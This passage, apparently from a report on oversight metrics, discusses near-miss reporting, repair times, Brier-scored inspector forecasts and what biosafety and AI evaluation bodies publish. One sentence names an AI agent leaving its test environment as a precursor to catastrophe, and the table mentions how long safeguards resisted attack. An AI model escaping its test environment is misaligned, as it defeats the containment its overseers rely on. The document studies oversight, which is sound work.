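Near misses are common enough to count, but a rise in reports can mean either more near misses or better reporting. It helps to compare the reports with a record that staff have no reason to alter, as Levine and colleagues did with compensation claims. For a laboratory, this might be visits to the occupational health clinic, and for an AI company, the automatic logs of its monitoring software.

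Another useful measure is the share of incidents that an organisation reports before anyone else discovers them. Texas A&M would have scored badly in 2007, because an outside group exposed an infection that the university had not reported. This measure is harder to misread than the total number of incidents, although it leaves out incidents that nobody ever discovers.

#### Time to correction

An average repair time that covers only completed repairs makes slow organisations look faster than they are. If a laboratory fixes nine faults in 20 days each and leaves a tenth open for 400 days, its average for completed repairs is 20 days. Including the open fault raises the average to 58 days, and it will keep rising until that fault is fixed. An overseer should therefore publish the number of overdue faults and the age of the oldest, and return to test a sample of the faults that organisations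 say they have fixed.

#### Predictions

If inspectors understand which laboratories are dangerous, they should be able to predict where accidents will happen. They could give each laboratory a probability of a serious release in the coming year. A year later someone would calculate the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if a release happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Suppose 10 of 100 laboratories have a release. An inspector who gave every laboratory a 10% chance would score 0.09. Another inspector might give 20 laboratories a 40% chance and the other 80 a 2.5% chance. If eight of the releases happened in the first group and two in the second, that inspector would score 0.0675, which is better because the forecasts separated risky laboratories from safer ones.

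Inspectors would have to keep their forecasts secret until the year ended, because a laboratory that learned it had a high score might improve or stop reporting. A warning that leads to a repair would also look like a failed prediction, so the fairest test uses laboratories where nobody acted on the forecast. Nobody can score predictions of a catastrophe that has never happened, but evaluators can predict its likely precursors, such as an AI agent leaving its test environment.

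### What the bodies publish

| Body | What it publishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Select Agent Program | Inspections, findings by severity, losses, releases and illnesses | How long laboratories take to fix faults |
| Institutional biosafety committees | Minutes of meetings since June 2025 | Incident reports, which NIH's draft policy would require |
| AISI | Selected test results, including how long safeguards resisted attack | How often companies fix what it finds |
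| CAISI | Assessments until June 2026 | Later assessments, which the administration has stopped it from publishing |
| EU AI Office | Its powers and procedures | Test results, since it had not used its evaluation powers by late November 2026 |
| METR | Methods, main conclusions and some account of redactions | Evidence that companies redact |

Bodies that oversee biotechnology publish more about outcomes than those that oversee AI, mainly because laboratories have had to report accidents for years. The AI bodies publish more about what their tests found, but those results describe the models rather than how much safer the testers made them. None of these bodies appears to publish how many deliberately planted faults its staff find, or to score predictions against later incidents.

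The select agent program could start by using its existing records to check whether laboratories with high risk scores later reported more releases. It was using such scores by 2020. CDC's internal reviewers recommended in 2015 that the program look for links between inspection findings and risk. In 2017, officials told GAO that they did not yet have the tools to do this but were moving to a new database, which has been in use since 2019. The program could publish what it finds without naming any laboratory.
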